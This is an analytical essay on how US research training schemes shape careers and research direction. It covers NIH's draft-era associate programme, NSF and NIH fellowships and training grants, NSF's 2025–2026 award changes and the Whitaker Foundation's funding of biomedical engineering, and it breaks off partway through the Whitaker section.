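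Anthony Fauci, who later directed NIH's infectious disease institute, said he came to NIH "because I didn't have any choice". Robert Lefkowitz left a hospital internship at Columbia and, as he recalls in *My Adventures as an NIH Yellow Beret* (Lefkowitz and Hall, 2021), was "leaving medicine behind for a two-year research stint". According to HistoryNet, four men in the 1968 intake of roughly 200 arrived with little or no research experience and later won Nobel Prizes: Lefkowitz, Joseph Goldstein, Michael Brown and Harold Varmus.

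The draft therefore weakened but did not remove the usual link between wanting a research career and applying for research training. The men NIH interviewed had published an average of 0.9 papers before applying, compared with 0.3 for other medical graduates of the period, and came from medical schools with nearly twice as much NIH funding.

### What the associates did in Bethesda

Associates joined one of three tracks. Research associates spent most of their time in the laboratory, clinical associates divided theirs between the laboratory and the wards of NIH's research hospital, and staff associates also learned research administration. NIH offered evening courses in basic science. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate on the staff, thought associates should choose their own problems instead of acting as "servants" in a supervisor's project. But candidates had to match with a particular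 laboratory and mentor at interview, which narrowed their choice of problems before they arrived.

NIH wanted its doctors to move between patients and laboratory work. James Shannon, its director from 1955 to 1968, organised the campus to bring the two together, with patients' rooms next to laboratories on each floor of the hospital. In this approach, now called translational research, a doctor notices something odd in a patient, investigates it in the laboratory, and applies the result to treatment. Goldstein and Brown became the standard example. At NIH they saw patients with an inherited condition that causes very high cholesterol. They later traced it to missing receptors for low-density lipoprotein, the particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, and their discovery helped lead to statin drugs.

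### Comparing associates with the men NIH turned away

Before Azoulay and colleagues' study, the main evaluation was *The Vietnam War and Medical Research*, by Khot, Park and Longstreth. It compared former associates with other doctors who had joined medical school faculties. Associates were about 1.5 times as likely to become full professors, twice as likely to chair a department and three times as likely to become dean of a medical school. But everyone in the comparison had already chosen an academic career, so it can't show whether the programme drew doctors into research. It also doesn't separate the programme's effect from the effect of how associates were selected.

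A better comparison became possible in 2015, when an NIH archivist, Barbara Harkins, found boxes of index cards in the National Archives that historians had thought destroyed. The cards recorded applicants whom NIH had interviewed but not accepted. Azoulay and colleagues combined them with the cards for successful applicants and traced the careers of both groups to 2017, using CVs, medical licences, publication databases and grant records. They could not trace 13 men, which left 3,075 who had applied between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. All of them had passed a first round of selection based on their written applications, so this is close to a near-miss comparison, although no ranking shows how close each unsuccessful applicant came to being accepted.

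Many of the men who did not attend learned research in university hospitals, others served elsewhere in the Public Health Service, and only one appears to have served in the Vietnam theatre. Associates spent only about six months longer in training on average. Azoulay and colleagues were therefore comparing NIH's training with the ordinary training that ambitious young doctors received elsewhere.

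The two groups still differed at the start. For example, 38% of associates belonged to a medical honours society, compared with 26% of the others. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for these differences by weighting. They estimated each man's chance of attending from his record before admission, including his medical school, his publications, any PhD, and the number of NIH institutes he had applied to. A statistical procedure selected the useful predictors from 372 candidates. They then gave more weight to men who had attended despite a low estimated chance, or had not attended despite a high one.

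If 80 of 100 applicants with strong records attend, and 40 of 100 with weaker records do, strong applicants make up two-thirds of those who attend but a quarter of those who do not. Weighting counts each man as one divided by the probability, given his record, of his attending if he attends, or of his not attending if he does not. A strong applicant who attends counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people, and one who does not counts as 1/0.2, or 5 people.

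| Applicants | Attended | Weighted total | Did not attend | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with strong records | 80 | 80 × 1.25 = 100 | 20 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| 100 with weaker records | 40 | 40 × 2.5 = 100 | 60 | 60 × 1.67 = 100 |

After weighting, strong applicants make up half of each group, so a strong record can no longer explain a difference between the groups. Among the real applicants, weighting removed nearly all of the gap in early publications, adjusted for the journals' standing. The averages were 6.6 for associates and 3.3 for the others before weighting, and 5.4 and 5.5 after.

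For papers, patents and grants, Azoulay and colleagues added another set of weights, based on each man's chance of leaving research when his training ended. They used these weights to estimate how much the groups' output would have differed if everyone had stayed in research.

Weighting can balance only the traits that somebody recorded. The Vietnam draft lotteries of 1969, 1970 and 1971 cannot be used to balance the unrecorded ones, because having his number called made no detectable difference to whether an applicant attended NIH. The lotteries ordered men for conscription by date of birth, and 1,898 of the applicants were of an age to receive a number. Most of these men drew their numbers years before they applied, while they could postpone service as students, and doctors in any case faced their own draft. If being called had made men more likely to attend, chance would have sent some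 doctors to NIH and kept similar ones away, and researchers could have compared the two groups to estimate the effect of the training.

### Careers and output

The table gives the results from the March 2020 draft of the study, which *Research Policy* published in 2021.

| Outcome | Associates | Other applicants | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points |
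| Last job in research | 52% | 30% | 19 percentage points |
| Papers published after training | 77.8 | 37.3 | 63% to 68% more |
| Patents | 1.7 | 0.7 | 63% more |
| Funding from major NIH grants | $3.1 million | $1.2 million | 66% more |

After weighting, the odds of taking a research job as a first job were 2.17 times as high for associates as for the other applicants. The odds are the number of men who took a research job divided by the number who did not. Azoulay and colleagues write in their abstract that associates were "twice as likely" to choose research, which is misleading because that choice was so common. Adding 17 points to the other applicants' 46% gives 63%, so associates were about 1.4 times as likely to choose research. The gap lasted, as the share of associates in research fell by a quarter between their first and last jobs, while the share among the others fell by about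 a third.

The main estimate is that the programme increased the number of papers by 67.7%, while an appendix table that uses both sets of weights implies 63%. Some of this increase arose because more associates had jobs in which they were expected to publish, but how much is uncertain, and the two drafts of the study suggest different answers. In the 2019 draft, Azoulay and colleagues found that the programme raised output by 72% across all applicants but by only 31% among those who began their careers in research jobs. They concluded that the move into research was an important reason for the gap. In 2020 they instead used the weights for leaving research, found that these reduced the estimate only slightly, and gave this explanation less emphasis.

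Both methods have weaknesses. If the programme drew men into research who would otherwise have gone into practice, and they were less productive than the rest, leaving out everyone in practice makes the training look less effective than it was. The newer method uses early records to predict who will leave research, and those predictions are imperfect. It is reasonable to think that the programme both brought doctors into research and made them more productive, but estimates of how much each effect contributed are not very reliable.

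The most successful alumni make the gap between associates and other applicants look larger than it was for a typical associate. Seven associates won Nobel Prizes, while none of the other applicants did. 7.7% of associates joined the biomedical elite, compared with 2.2% of the others, by Azoulay and colleagues' definition, which counts membership of the national academies, Nobel Prizes and two prestigious research awards. But the programme increased the number of rarely cited papers as well as highly cited ones.

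The effect on output also shrank over time. It was about 103% for men who applied in 1965–69, 77% for 1970–72 and 15% for 1973–75, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Azoulay and colleagues think the most likely reason is that good research training had become available outside Bethesda. The 1965–69 figure is uncertain because it compares 959 associates with only 78 others. Most of the comparison group, 880 of the 1,146, applied in 1970–72, so the overall result depends heavily on three years at the height of the draft.

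### Could the interviewers have picked the better researchers?

Adjusting for recorded traits shrank the estimated effects on output by 25% to 50%. Adjusting for other traits might have shrunk them further. The selectors had academic transcripts and references, much of which NIH later destroyed, and they interviewed the candidates. Azoulay and colleagues had neither the references nor any interview notes.

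The interviewers may not have learned much about the candidates. Donald Fredrickson, an early associate who later helped choose his successors, called the task "extremely difficult" because few candidates had done any research. Harold Varmus believed he won his place largely because he had studied literature. The scientist who interviewed him, Ira Pastan, was married to a poet who complained that his colleagues seldom talked about books. Research on unstructured interviews suggests that they add little to what is in a candidate's file. In 1979, Texas legislators made a medical school in Houston admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews, and these students did as well as the ones it had chosen.

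Yet this is only partly reassuring, because a reference from someone who has watched a student in a laboratory may reveal more than an interview does. In the 2019 draft, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that unrecorded traits would have to be 1.5 to 2.3 times as strongly connected with attendance as the recorded traits to account for the whole effect. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, but could explain a good deal more than the weighting removed.

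Other checks are consistent with a training effect. The effect on papers was at least as large among men who had published nothing before they applied, whom selectors would have found hardest to judge. It also increased with time at NIH, with men who stayed for two years publishing 49% more than those who did not attend, and men who stayed for three years publishing 106% more. The 12 who left within a year were similar to those who did not attend, but the group is too small to show much. The pattern by length of stay is also weak evidence, because supervisors had two years to learn who was good before anyone stayed for a third.

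### Did they study different questions?

Azoulay and colleagues classified the men's papers using the keywords that indexers at the National Library of Medicine attach to nearly every biomedical paper, about ten for each. Scientists don't choose the keywords for their own papers. A paper counted as disease-related if it had a keyword for a disease, and as laboratory work if it had one for a laboratory technique, an experimental organism such as the fruit fly, or a molecular structure or process. Clinical trials formed their own category. The remaining papers were basic science if they involved laboratory work but no disease, translational if they involved both, and "other clinical" if they involved a disease but no laboratory work. These categories covered 93% of the papers.

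Among the 2,584 men who published at least once after training, basic science made up 19.9% of the average associate's papers, compared with 10.4% for the average applicant who did not attend. Associates' share of translational papers was about 30% higher, and their share of clinical trials about 10% higher. Non-attendees had a larger share of papers in the "other clinical" category.

After weighting, associates published 2.15 times as many basic science papers as comparable men who did not attend, about one and a half times as many translational papers, and 1.48 times as many papers overall. Dividing the ratio for each kind of paper by the ratio for all papers gives the change in that kind's share. For basic papers, 2.15/1.48 is 1.45, a 45% larger share. The table applies this calculation to the estimates in the 2020 draft, for papers from the training years and from the rest of the men's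 careers.

| Kind of paper | Training years: ratio of papers | Change in share | Later career: ratio of papers | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 2.56 | +79% | 2.15 | +45% |
| Translational | 1.67 | +17% | 1.53 | +3% |
| Clinical trials | 1.65 | +15% | 1.54 | +4% |
| Other clinical | 0.90 | −37% | 1.15 | −23% |
| All papers | 1.43 | | 1.48 | |

These ratios are based on estimates with wide margins of error, so the small changes may be noise. The large changes suggest that NIH training moved doctors towards laboratory science and away from purely clinical studies, and that much of this shift lasted for the rest of their careers. That is strong evidence of imprinting, though the shift weakened once they left NIH. It may have weakened partly because the other applicants took up laboratory methods as these spread through medicine. The later figures are averages over whole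 careers, so we can't tell from them when the gap narrowed.

Azoulay and colleagues draw a somewhat different conclusion, that the trainees acquired a distinct translational style. Their evidence for this is weaker. Associates wrote more translational papers, but translational work was hardly a larger share of their output. The 2019 draft, which defined laboratory work more narrowly, measured shares directly and found the same pattern. The share of papers using experimental organisms rose by 49% and the share concerned with disease fell by 9%, while the translational share rose by 10%, an estimate whose margin of error easily includes zero. Some narrower measures do fit the claim. For instance, the share of associates' papers that reported clinical trials citing translational work was 29% higher. A doctor who writes both basic and clinical papers may also be connecting the two in a way that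 classifying each paper separately misses.

The change in direction might also reflect selection. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that interviewers could spot an aptitude for translational research in particular, beyond general ability. They are probably right about aptitude, but interviewers could also have selected for interests. The interviewers included the heads of the laboratories that would take the associates, and a scientist who worked with cells had reason to prefer a candidate who wanted to do the same. However, the effect on basic science papers was about as large for clinical associates, who had applied for work on the wards, as for research associates. The two groups often ended up in the same laboratories, so this is what one would expect if where they worked mattered more than what they had planned to do.

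### The next generation

Azoulay and colleagues also looked for each applicant's own trainees. Biomedical papers conventionally list the junior researcher who did the work first and the head of the laboratory last, so the team searched for papers whose last author was an applicant and whose first author was then close to finishing a doctorate or medical degree or had recently done so. They then checked which of these junior researchers went on to win an R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent research project.

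Associates trained an average of 0.76 future R01 winners each, compared with 0.21 for the other applicants, a ratio of 3.6. Adjusting only for the year a man left medical school and whether he held a PhD reduces the ratio to 2.4. The full weighting reduces it to 1.6, meaning that associates trained 61% more future R01 winners, with a margin of error from about 5% to 146%. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

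These figures show that alumni trained more people who succeeded in research, which is good evidence that imprinting affected the number of researchers in a second generation. However, ambitious students seek out eminent supervisors, and some would have won the same grants after training in another laboratory. There is no evidence on whether the trainees took up the alumni's questions or methods, because nobody sorted the trainees' papers by kind.

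### From one campus to American medicine

At the peak in 1973, NIH took only about 2.5% of the men graduating from medical school as associates, so any influence they had on medicine as a whole had to come through the positions they later held. It helped that many alumni joined medical school faculties while the schools were expanding. The number of faculty members at American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005. Khot and colleagues' figures on professors, chairs and deans suggest that alumni were well placed to influence hiring and training. Azoulay and colleagues believe that the alumni's way of working became an informal model for doctors who do research. Their evidence is mostly the recollections of people who had been in the programme, and they did not measure how the mix of research in American medicine changed.

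The alumni also did not secure a steady supply of successors. Researchers were already calling the clinical investigator an endangered species in 1979. Garrison and Deschamps (2014), in *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, found that the number of doctors winning their first major NIH grant was the same as 30 years earlier, but that they made up a smaller share of first-time winners. Kelly (2024), in *Replenishing the physician-scientist pipeline in the post–late bloomer era*, was still calling for more doctors to enter research. By then, NIH and several foundations had spent decades trying to train them, including through grants for combined medical and research degrees.

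The programme's unusual setting makes it difficult to copy. The draft gathered many of the country's most able young doctors on one campus, where the research hospital had plenty of money and senior scientists had few teaching duties. Without a war, a similar programme would attract fewer applicants, and a larger share of them would already want to do research, so there would be fewer people it could persuade to take up research. Azoulay and colleagues warn against drawing broad policy lessons from their result, which they describe as proof that such a programme can work.

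They also left out the 34 women who had been interviewed, because women did not face the draft and may have had other reasons to apply. The results therefore apply to men who entered medicine when it was overwhelmingly male. Women who trained in the same laboratories might have gained as much, but they would have looked for jobs in medical schools where nearly all the senior staff were men.

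## US graduate fellowships and training grants

NIH trained its associates on one campus, under scientists it employed. NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) also pay for training at universities across the country, through two much larger schemes that are still running. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship pays individual students, who keep the money if they change university. NIH's National Research Service Awards, which date from 1974, pay some people individually and many others through grants to university programmes. Economists who compared winners of these awards with similar people who did not win have learned far more about the winners' degrees, papers and jobs than about what they chose to study.

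### How the two agencies select

Applicants for the NSF fellowship submit a research plan and a personal statement, usually in the last year of an undergraduate degree or early in graduate school. Panels of scientists from the applicant's field rate the applications, and NSF makes the final choice. About one applicant in six usually wins. Applicants in the second-highest rating group who don't win receive an Honorable Mention. Fellows can use their three years of funding over a five-year period.

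Until 2025, the number of GRFP awards in each field depended mainly on how many people applied in that field, according to Brennan and Muller-Parker's *Selection Bias for Fields of Study in NSF's 2025 GRFP Awards*. Students' interests therefore largely determined the mix of fields, and NSF influenced it mostly through its list of eligible subjects.

In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent about $751 million on National Research Service Awards for 16,370 undergraduates, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Students on NIH training grants look for a supervisor and a project within a subject that the agency has already approved.

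NIH institutes consider topic even when they award individual fellowships. The best-studied of these is the F32, which goes to people who already hold doctorates. Applicants propose a project with a sponsor who will mentor them, and outside scientists score the proposal. Staff at the institute that would fund it then weigh the scores against the institute's scientific needs, and programme officers defend the proposals that fit best. For *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, Heggeness and colleagues interviewed staff and checked the records for 1996 to 2008. They found that about one application in eight received a decision that did not follow the order of the scores. Some of these decisions had other causes, such as administrative problems, but the institutes clearly used their discretion to favour topics they wanted.

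### Do NSF fellows choose their own questions?

The usual argument for fellowships is that students with their own funding can follow their own interests. *Reinventing postgraduate training in the plant sciences* makes this argument, proposing to pay more trainees directly so that their interests and career goals drive their training, rather than whatever money a laboratory happens to have. Supervisors would also have to compete for students and might become better mentors. *Improving graduate student mentorship by investing in traineeship grants*, from the American think tank IFP, makes a similar complaint about research assistantships but favours giving grants to programmes.

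NSF paid for the main test of this argument. In 2012 the research organisation NORC surveyed more than 10,000 people who had won fellowships or Honorable Mentions between 1994 and 2011, with a 78% response rate. To estimate the fellowship's effect, Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, left out the winners whom the panels had rated highest and compared the rest with the Honorable Mentions, who came from the same second-highest group. They weighted the two groups to balance their backgrounds, much as Azoulay and colleagues did for the NIH associates.

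| What respondents reported about graduate school | Fellows compared with Honorable Mentions (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities to choose research projects | +0.102 | Yes |
| Ease of changing supervisor | +0.021 | No |
| Ease of changing department | −0.054 | No |
| Changed field of study | −0.057 | No |
| Interdisciplinary research | −0.012 | No |
| Training received in research, teaching, industry and policy | −0.100 | Yes |
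| Opportunities to do research through training | −0.102 | Yes |

A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small, since the average fellow reported more choice than 54% of the Honorable Mentions and 50% would mean no difference. Fellows also reported a loss of training about as large as their gain in choice. They were less likely to have held research assistantships, and professors told the evaluators that fellows were missing the chance to work on larger and more complex projects. Bartolone and colleagues recommended that NSF loosen its limits on assistantships during the paid years.

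This is the closest any evaluation of the NSF fellowship comes to measuring research direction, but it measures only how free people remembered feeling. Bartolone and colleagues did not sort dissertations by topic, so a fellow who felt free and then chose the project her supervisor would have assigned counts the same as one who chose a different project. The result for interdisciplinary research is more informative because it concerns what students did. Supporters of fellowships often expect independent students to work across disciplines, but these fellows did so no more than the other students. NSF has paid for interdisciplinary training through separate traineeships.

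Interviews help explain why the gain in choice was so small. Two of the students whom Denton and colleagues interviewed for *Agentic Actions and Agentic Perspectives Among Fellowship-Funded Engineering Doctoral Students* had used their fellowships to leave a supervisor. One supervisor told the departing student to give up the award, but she refused because she had earned it. The interviews show less independence in choosing projects. One student liked knowing she could go down "some weird research path" but added that "I rarely do deviate". Another, who was pleased with his freedom, chose among several projects his supervisor had proposed.

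This is unsurprising in a laboratory subject, because the supervisor controls the equipment and knows which problems a student can finish. So for many students, the fellowship widens the choice of supervisor more than the choice of research question. That can still affect a field's priorities if students move towards supervisors with new ideas, but Denton and colleagues' sample is too small and too concentrated in one university to show whether they do.

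The anthropologist John Hawks argued in *How the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship is slowly turning into a dissertation grant* that students who already have a supervisor gain even less. He noted that 57.7% of the fellows in NORC's sample were already in a graduate programme when they won the award. In his own subjects, biological anthropology and archaeology, only 7 of one year's 27 winners still seemed to be at their undergraduate university, and four more listed no university.

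Hawks argued that a final-year undergraduate with a fellowship can look for the best mentor in the country, while a second-year graduate student has usually written the winning proposal with a mentor's help and is then tied to that mentor's topic for three more years. He called this "intellectual canalization". The more an application resembles a research proposal, the more it favors applicants who have already settled on a topic. Hawks wanted NSF to judge applicants on undergraduate achievement instead.

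His count covers two small subjects, and he had to infer from a public list who was already enrolled. But the students with later awards in Denton and colleagues' study mostly said the money had not changed their projects, as we would expect if he is right. His remedy has drawbacks, though, because an undergraduate record is a poorer guide to research ability than a proposal and may favour students from rich universities even more.

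MIT, with about 4,500 undergraduates, had 88 winners in NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP) in 2026, while the University of Texas system, with about 200,000, had about 63, according to NeuroDojo's *Record number of NSF GRFP awards in 2026* (2026). NSF publishes little about who applies, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap is due to the review panels. Whatever the cause, a program that draws heavily on a few universities is likely to reflect their research interests.

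### Effects on degrees, papers and careers

The other evaluations compare careers. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, followed 3,678 people who received NSF fellowships or Honorable Mentions between 1995 and 2005, matching the two groups on pre-award characteristics. Winning a fellowship raised the probability of completing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points, of taking a postdoctoral fellowship by 5.7 points, and of taking any academic research position by 4.3 points. It had no detectable effect on whether a graduate's first job was on the tenure track. Fellows also had more publications, citations and co-authors. Graddy-Reed and colleagues call the effects positive but modest.

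Graddy-Reed and colleagues had worried that independence might cut students off from the apprenticeship that trains scientists, but fellows were more likely than Honorable Mentions to write papers with their supervisors. This is reassuring about training, and it fits awkwardly with the idea that fellows work independently. The difference may be partly because fellows published more papers of every kind. Co-authorship doesn't show whose idea a paper was, and the study's measures of output and collaboration don't show whether fellows moved into different subjects.

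Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016) reached a less favourable result for federal fellowships and training grants. In a national census of new PhDs, biomedical research assistants were more likely to take research jobs than students on these awards, a gap that *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* also reports. If assistantships caused the whole gap, moving students onto fellowships would reduce the number of biomedical researchers.

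The two studies differ partly because they compare different people. Graddy-Reed and colleagues compared winners with applicants who had come close to winning, in four broad areas of science. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari compared students by their main source of support, and supervisors choose assistants who are keen on laboratory work, an interest many fellows may not share. The first comparison is the better guide to how an award affects the winner. It is less useful for deciding between fellowships and assistantships in general, because the applicants who just missed an NSF fellowship were already among the strongest students in the country. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari measured the type of job students took, so their result does not show whether assistants and fellows worked on different questions.

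The evidence on how NIH training grants affect careers is mostly correlational. Federally commissioned evaluations found that people who had been through formal training programmes stayed in research at higher rates than people who had not. *Postdoctoral T32 training is correlated with obtaining an academic primarily research faculty position* reports a similar pattern for postdoctoral trainees (T32 is NIH's code for an institutional training grant). Programme directors choose trainees they expect to do well, so selection explains an unknown part of these differences. The studies track whether people stayed in research and what posts they held, but not what subjects they worked on, which is a serious omission because these grants are often meant to build up a particular subject.

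NIH has better records for the postdoctoral fellowship because it keeps the scores of unsuccessful applicants. An earlier study used these scores for a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and below a funding cut-off, and found that a fellowship raised publications by 20% over the next five years. Heggeness and colleagues object that the method needs a real cut-off. Suppose an institute has ten applicants and money for four. If it funds the four with the best scores, the fourth and fifth applicants are nearly alike and make a fair comparison. If it skips the third to fund the seventh, whose topic it prefers, there is no longer a clear cut-off around which to compare applicants.

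They instead matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. The table shows how much this matching narrowed the gap among the 14,276 people they analysed.

| Later success at NIH | Fellows | Unsuccessful applicants | Gap before matching | Estimated effect of the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won any NIH research project grant | 26.6% | 16.5% | 10.1 points | 4.0 to 6.3 points |
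| Won an R01 or equivalent grant | 20.4% | 12.2% | 8.2 points | 2.6 to 4.6 points |

Roughly half of the apparent benefit was therefore a selection effect, and some of the rest could be too. Staff who override the scores favour topics that suit their institute, and the same institutes award the later grants. An applicant with a favoured topic would have a better chance of winning both the fellowship and a later grant, even if the fellowship taught her nothing. Heggeness and colleagues think such hidden differences are small because the applicants are so similar.

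The overrides would also make a good test of whether fellowships influence the direction of research. Some people won fellowships over applicants with better scores because of their topic, and a researcher could check whether they were still working on it ten years later. Heggeness and colleagues measured later applications and grants but did not measure whether fellows stayed with their topics.

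### More trainees and more PhDs

Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, studied whole fields instead of individuals. Their data cover nearly everyone who has earned an American PhD in science or engineering since 1950, and who paid for the training. Using changes in support across agencies and over time, they estimate that each additional government-funded trainee adds roughly one PhD. The figure would be close to zero if public money only replaced what universities would have spent anyway.

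The one-for-one figure seems hard to reconcile with the gain of 2.5 percentage points in degree completion among NSF fellows. If the figure holds for fellowships, a thousand of them would produce about 1,000 additional PhDs, with only about 25 of those among the fellows and the rest among other students. University administrators told Bartolone and colleagues how this could happen. When a student wins an NSF fellowship, the department can spend the money it had set aside for her on another student.

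That person is likely to be a research or teaching assistant. An assistant paid from a research grant usually works on the grant's question, so a scheme that gives fellows complete freedom could still expand a field mostly in directions its established scientists had already chosen. This is a possibility rather than a finding about NSF fellows, because it relies on an estimate by Shvadron and colleagues for government support in general.

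The one-for-one figure shows that public money can increase the number of researchers. Its effect on priorities depends on whether the extra trainees are concentrated in particular subjects. Shvadron and colleagues sort graduates into areas such as AI, quantum information and biotechnology, so their data could show shifts between subjects. But PhD counts don't show which questions graduates studied within a subject, or whether they stayed in it. Agencies may also have funded subjects that were already growing.

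### The NSF awards of 2025 and 2026

NSF awarded between 2,000 and 2,600 new graduate fellowships a year from 2022 to 2024. In April 2025 it announced only 1,000. After protests it added 500 more, mostly in subjects the administration favoured, such as AI and quantum science. Brennan and Muller-Parker, both former NSF programme officers, found that none of the 500 went to the life sciences, the area with the most applicants. Over the whole 2025 round, awards fell by 59% in the life sciences and 50% in the social sciences, according to *New York Times* figures repeated in UMass Amherst's *Graduate Student Fellowships and Grants*.

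NSF funded a quarter fewer new fellows in 2025 than in 2024, even though its total commitment to new awards rose from $228 million to $387 million. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks changes in federal research funding, found that the commitment per new fellow rose from about $112,000 to about $258,000 because NSF set aside all three years' money at once. Grant Witness expected about 1,100 awards in 2026 if this continued.

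NSF instead made a record 2,599 offers, according to a *Nature* article reprinted in Scientific American as *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. NSF's own figure for 2026 is 2,500 awards, presumably because some recipients decline their offers. The article describes quantum science and AI as big winners, but its counts only partly support this.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
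|---|---|---|
| All awards | 1,500 | 2,599 |
| Engineering | 406 (27%) | 914 (35%) |
| Biological sciences | 214 (14%) | 486 (19%) |
| AI and machine learning | 88 (5.9%) | 103 (4.0%) |
| Quantum science | 38 (2.5%) | 53 (2.0%) |

The 2025 figures for AI and quantum science are calculated from the percentage increases in the article. Both subjects received more awards in 2026, but the total number of awards grew much faster, so their combined share fell from 8.4% to 6.0%. Engineering gained the most. Biology's share partly recovered but remained below the 21% to 27% it had received in each of the ten years before 2025. These labels are crude, since a fellow in engineering or biology may well work on AI.

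The two years show that NSF can change the mix of its fellows quickly. The effect on research fields is probably much smaller. Fellowships of all kinds are the main source of support for only a minority of American doctoral students in science and engineering, though the share is higher in the life sciences. A biologist who narrowly misses an NSF award also has a fair chance of funding from a supervisor's grant. The 2025 applicants would suit a study comparing the research directions of those who narrowly won and narrowly missed awards, because for many of them the result depended on their chosen subject rather than their ability, but their dissertations are still several years away.

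NSF also excluded second-year graduate students from applying for the 2026 awards, including some who had withdrawn earlier applications in order to try again, and published the rules about two months late. The exclusion partly does what Hawks wanted, since fewer winners will have a settled supervisor, although first-year students can still apply. Between January and April 2026, the agency returned at least 65 applications without review. Most of the rejections that Grant Witness examined were in the life sciences, and some proposals were nearly identical to ones that had earned an Honorable Mention a year earlier. NSF said the number of such returns had not changed substantially.

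Zhang reports that NSF expects to make 1,500 awards for 2027. The White House has asked Congress for deep cuts to the programme two years in a row, but its science office proposed expanding it in July 2026. NSF's call for 2027 applications no longer lists the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences as a sponsor, though it still sets a deadline for psychology and the social sciences.

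### Other schemes that closed or shrank

Several smaller American schemes have stopped or suspended funding. The Fulbright-Hays programme for doctoral research abroad cancelled its 2026 round after students had applied. In late November 2025, NSF suspended its Doctoral Dissertation Research Improvement Grants without explanation. These grants had supported 29 social science and humanities students at UMass Amherst since 2015. According to the university, four private organisations have also stopped funding graduate students through particular programmes within the past five years: the Institute for Citizens and Scholars, the Ford Foundation, the American Council of Learned Societies and the Social Science Research Council. Dissertation grants pay for projects that students have already designed, so losing them most affects students who work outside a supervisor's laboratory.

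Assistantships also suffered because they depend on professors' grants. UMass had to find replacement money for 48 graduate students after federal agencies cancelled grants there. In the second half of 2025, NIH began committing several years of funding upfront for many of its new awards, which reduced the number of new awards by 15%, according to its own analysis.

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) found in *Before the Exodus* that barely half of the young scientists they surveyed expected to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. People who say they may leave often stay, but if even a fraction of them go, their loss could affect American science more than any change in the mix of NSF fellows.

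## The Whitaker Foundation and the making of biomedical engineering

The Whitaker Foundation, an American charity that closed in 2006, paid universities to create new departments in one young field, biomedical engineering, whereas NSF and NIH mostly pay for training in existing departments. Biomedical engineers apply engineering to medicine and biology, for example by designing artificial hearts, building medical scanners and growing tissue. The number of American departments in the field more than tripled between 1991 and 2006. The foundation also supported graduate students, but it put far more money into professors and departments. The case therefore helps show what fellowships can do on their own and what else a field needs.

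### A foundation that planned to close

Uncas Whitaker was an engineer who made his fortune from the electrical connector manufacturer AMP. When he died in 1975, he and his wife Helen left $131 million to a foundation with no clearer mission than to "improve people's lives", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006). His family chose biomedical engineering because he had long wanted engineers to work on medical problems. The founding papers suggested spending the whole endowment within 40 years of his death, since he disliked bureaucracy and did not want his name on an institution that might stop following his wishes.

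The foundation made its first research grant in 1976. The recipient was William Pierce, a Penn State surgeon who developed artificial heart pumps (Anderson, *Whitaker F'dn awards to end*). For the next 15 years, the foundation gave away about 5% of its assets a year. In 1991, its governing committee decided to spend everything and close in 2006 (Bloom, 2005, *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*).

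The committee thought the field was stuck between two government agencies. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, NIH regularly rejected proposals that involved a lot of engineering, which it considered NSF's business, while NSF thought medical proposals belonged at NIH. Burtt Holmes, who chaired the foundation's board, told the Chronicle that only "massive spending" could close the gap. The foundation kept to biomedical engineering, turning down proposals to work overseas or to concentrate on particular diseases.

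The stock market boom of the 1990s then gave the foundation far more to spend than the original bequest, and it awarded as much as $60 million to $70 million a year. By its own count, it gave away $805 million in all, including more than $710 million for biomedical engineering.

| What the foundation paid for | Scale |
|---|---|
| Research grants to new faculty members | Close to 1,500 people |
| Graduate fellowships | More than 400 students |
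| Awards to universities for posts, curricula and departments | 30 to 38 new departments |
| Construction | Grants helped to pay for 13 buildings |

The Chronicle reports that $275 million went to young researchers in the last 15 years. The lower count of new departments also comes from the Chronicle, and the higher count comes from Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003).

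### From research grants to permanent posts

Professors who worked between engineering and medicine found it hard to win their first grant, and without one they could not produce the results that NIH wanted. Darrell Irvine, who studied immune cells and received one of the last Whitaker research grants, told Bloom it was "extremely unlikely that the NIH would have funded this work" at that stage. Peter Ma, who worked on materials for regrowing cartilage, said his grant supported him until he won NIH funding. Both men were grateful recipients, so their accounts don't show how often such grants were decisive.

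These researchers also needed somewhere to work. In 1990 about 50 American universities offered degrees in biomedical engineering, but many of the programmes were loose groups of professors rather than departments. Peter Katona, the foundation's president from 2000, describes them this way in his foreword to the Biomedical Engineering Society's *Celebrating 35 years of Biomedical Engineering*. Such a group usually can't hire professors, because a new professor needs a post in a department that pays the salary and decides on tenure.

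The foundation therefore paid universities to create posts. In *BME 2.0*, Miller, Brightman and colleagues (2023) count 110 awards of $1 million for hiring faculty. Some universities received several kinds of award in turn. The University of Rochester used a 2001 award to enlarge its faculty and then won $3 million towards a building (Campus Times, *Biomedical building funded*, 2004). Johns Hopkins received $17 million in 1998, which let it put up a building and hire ten faculty members (Washington Examiner, *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*).

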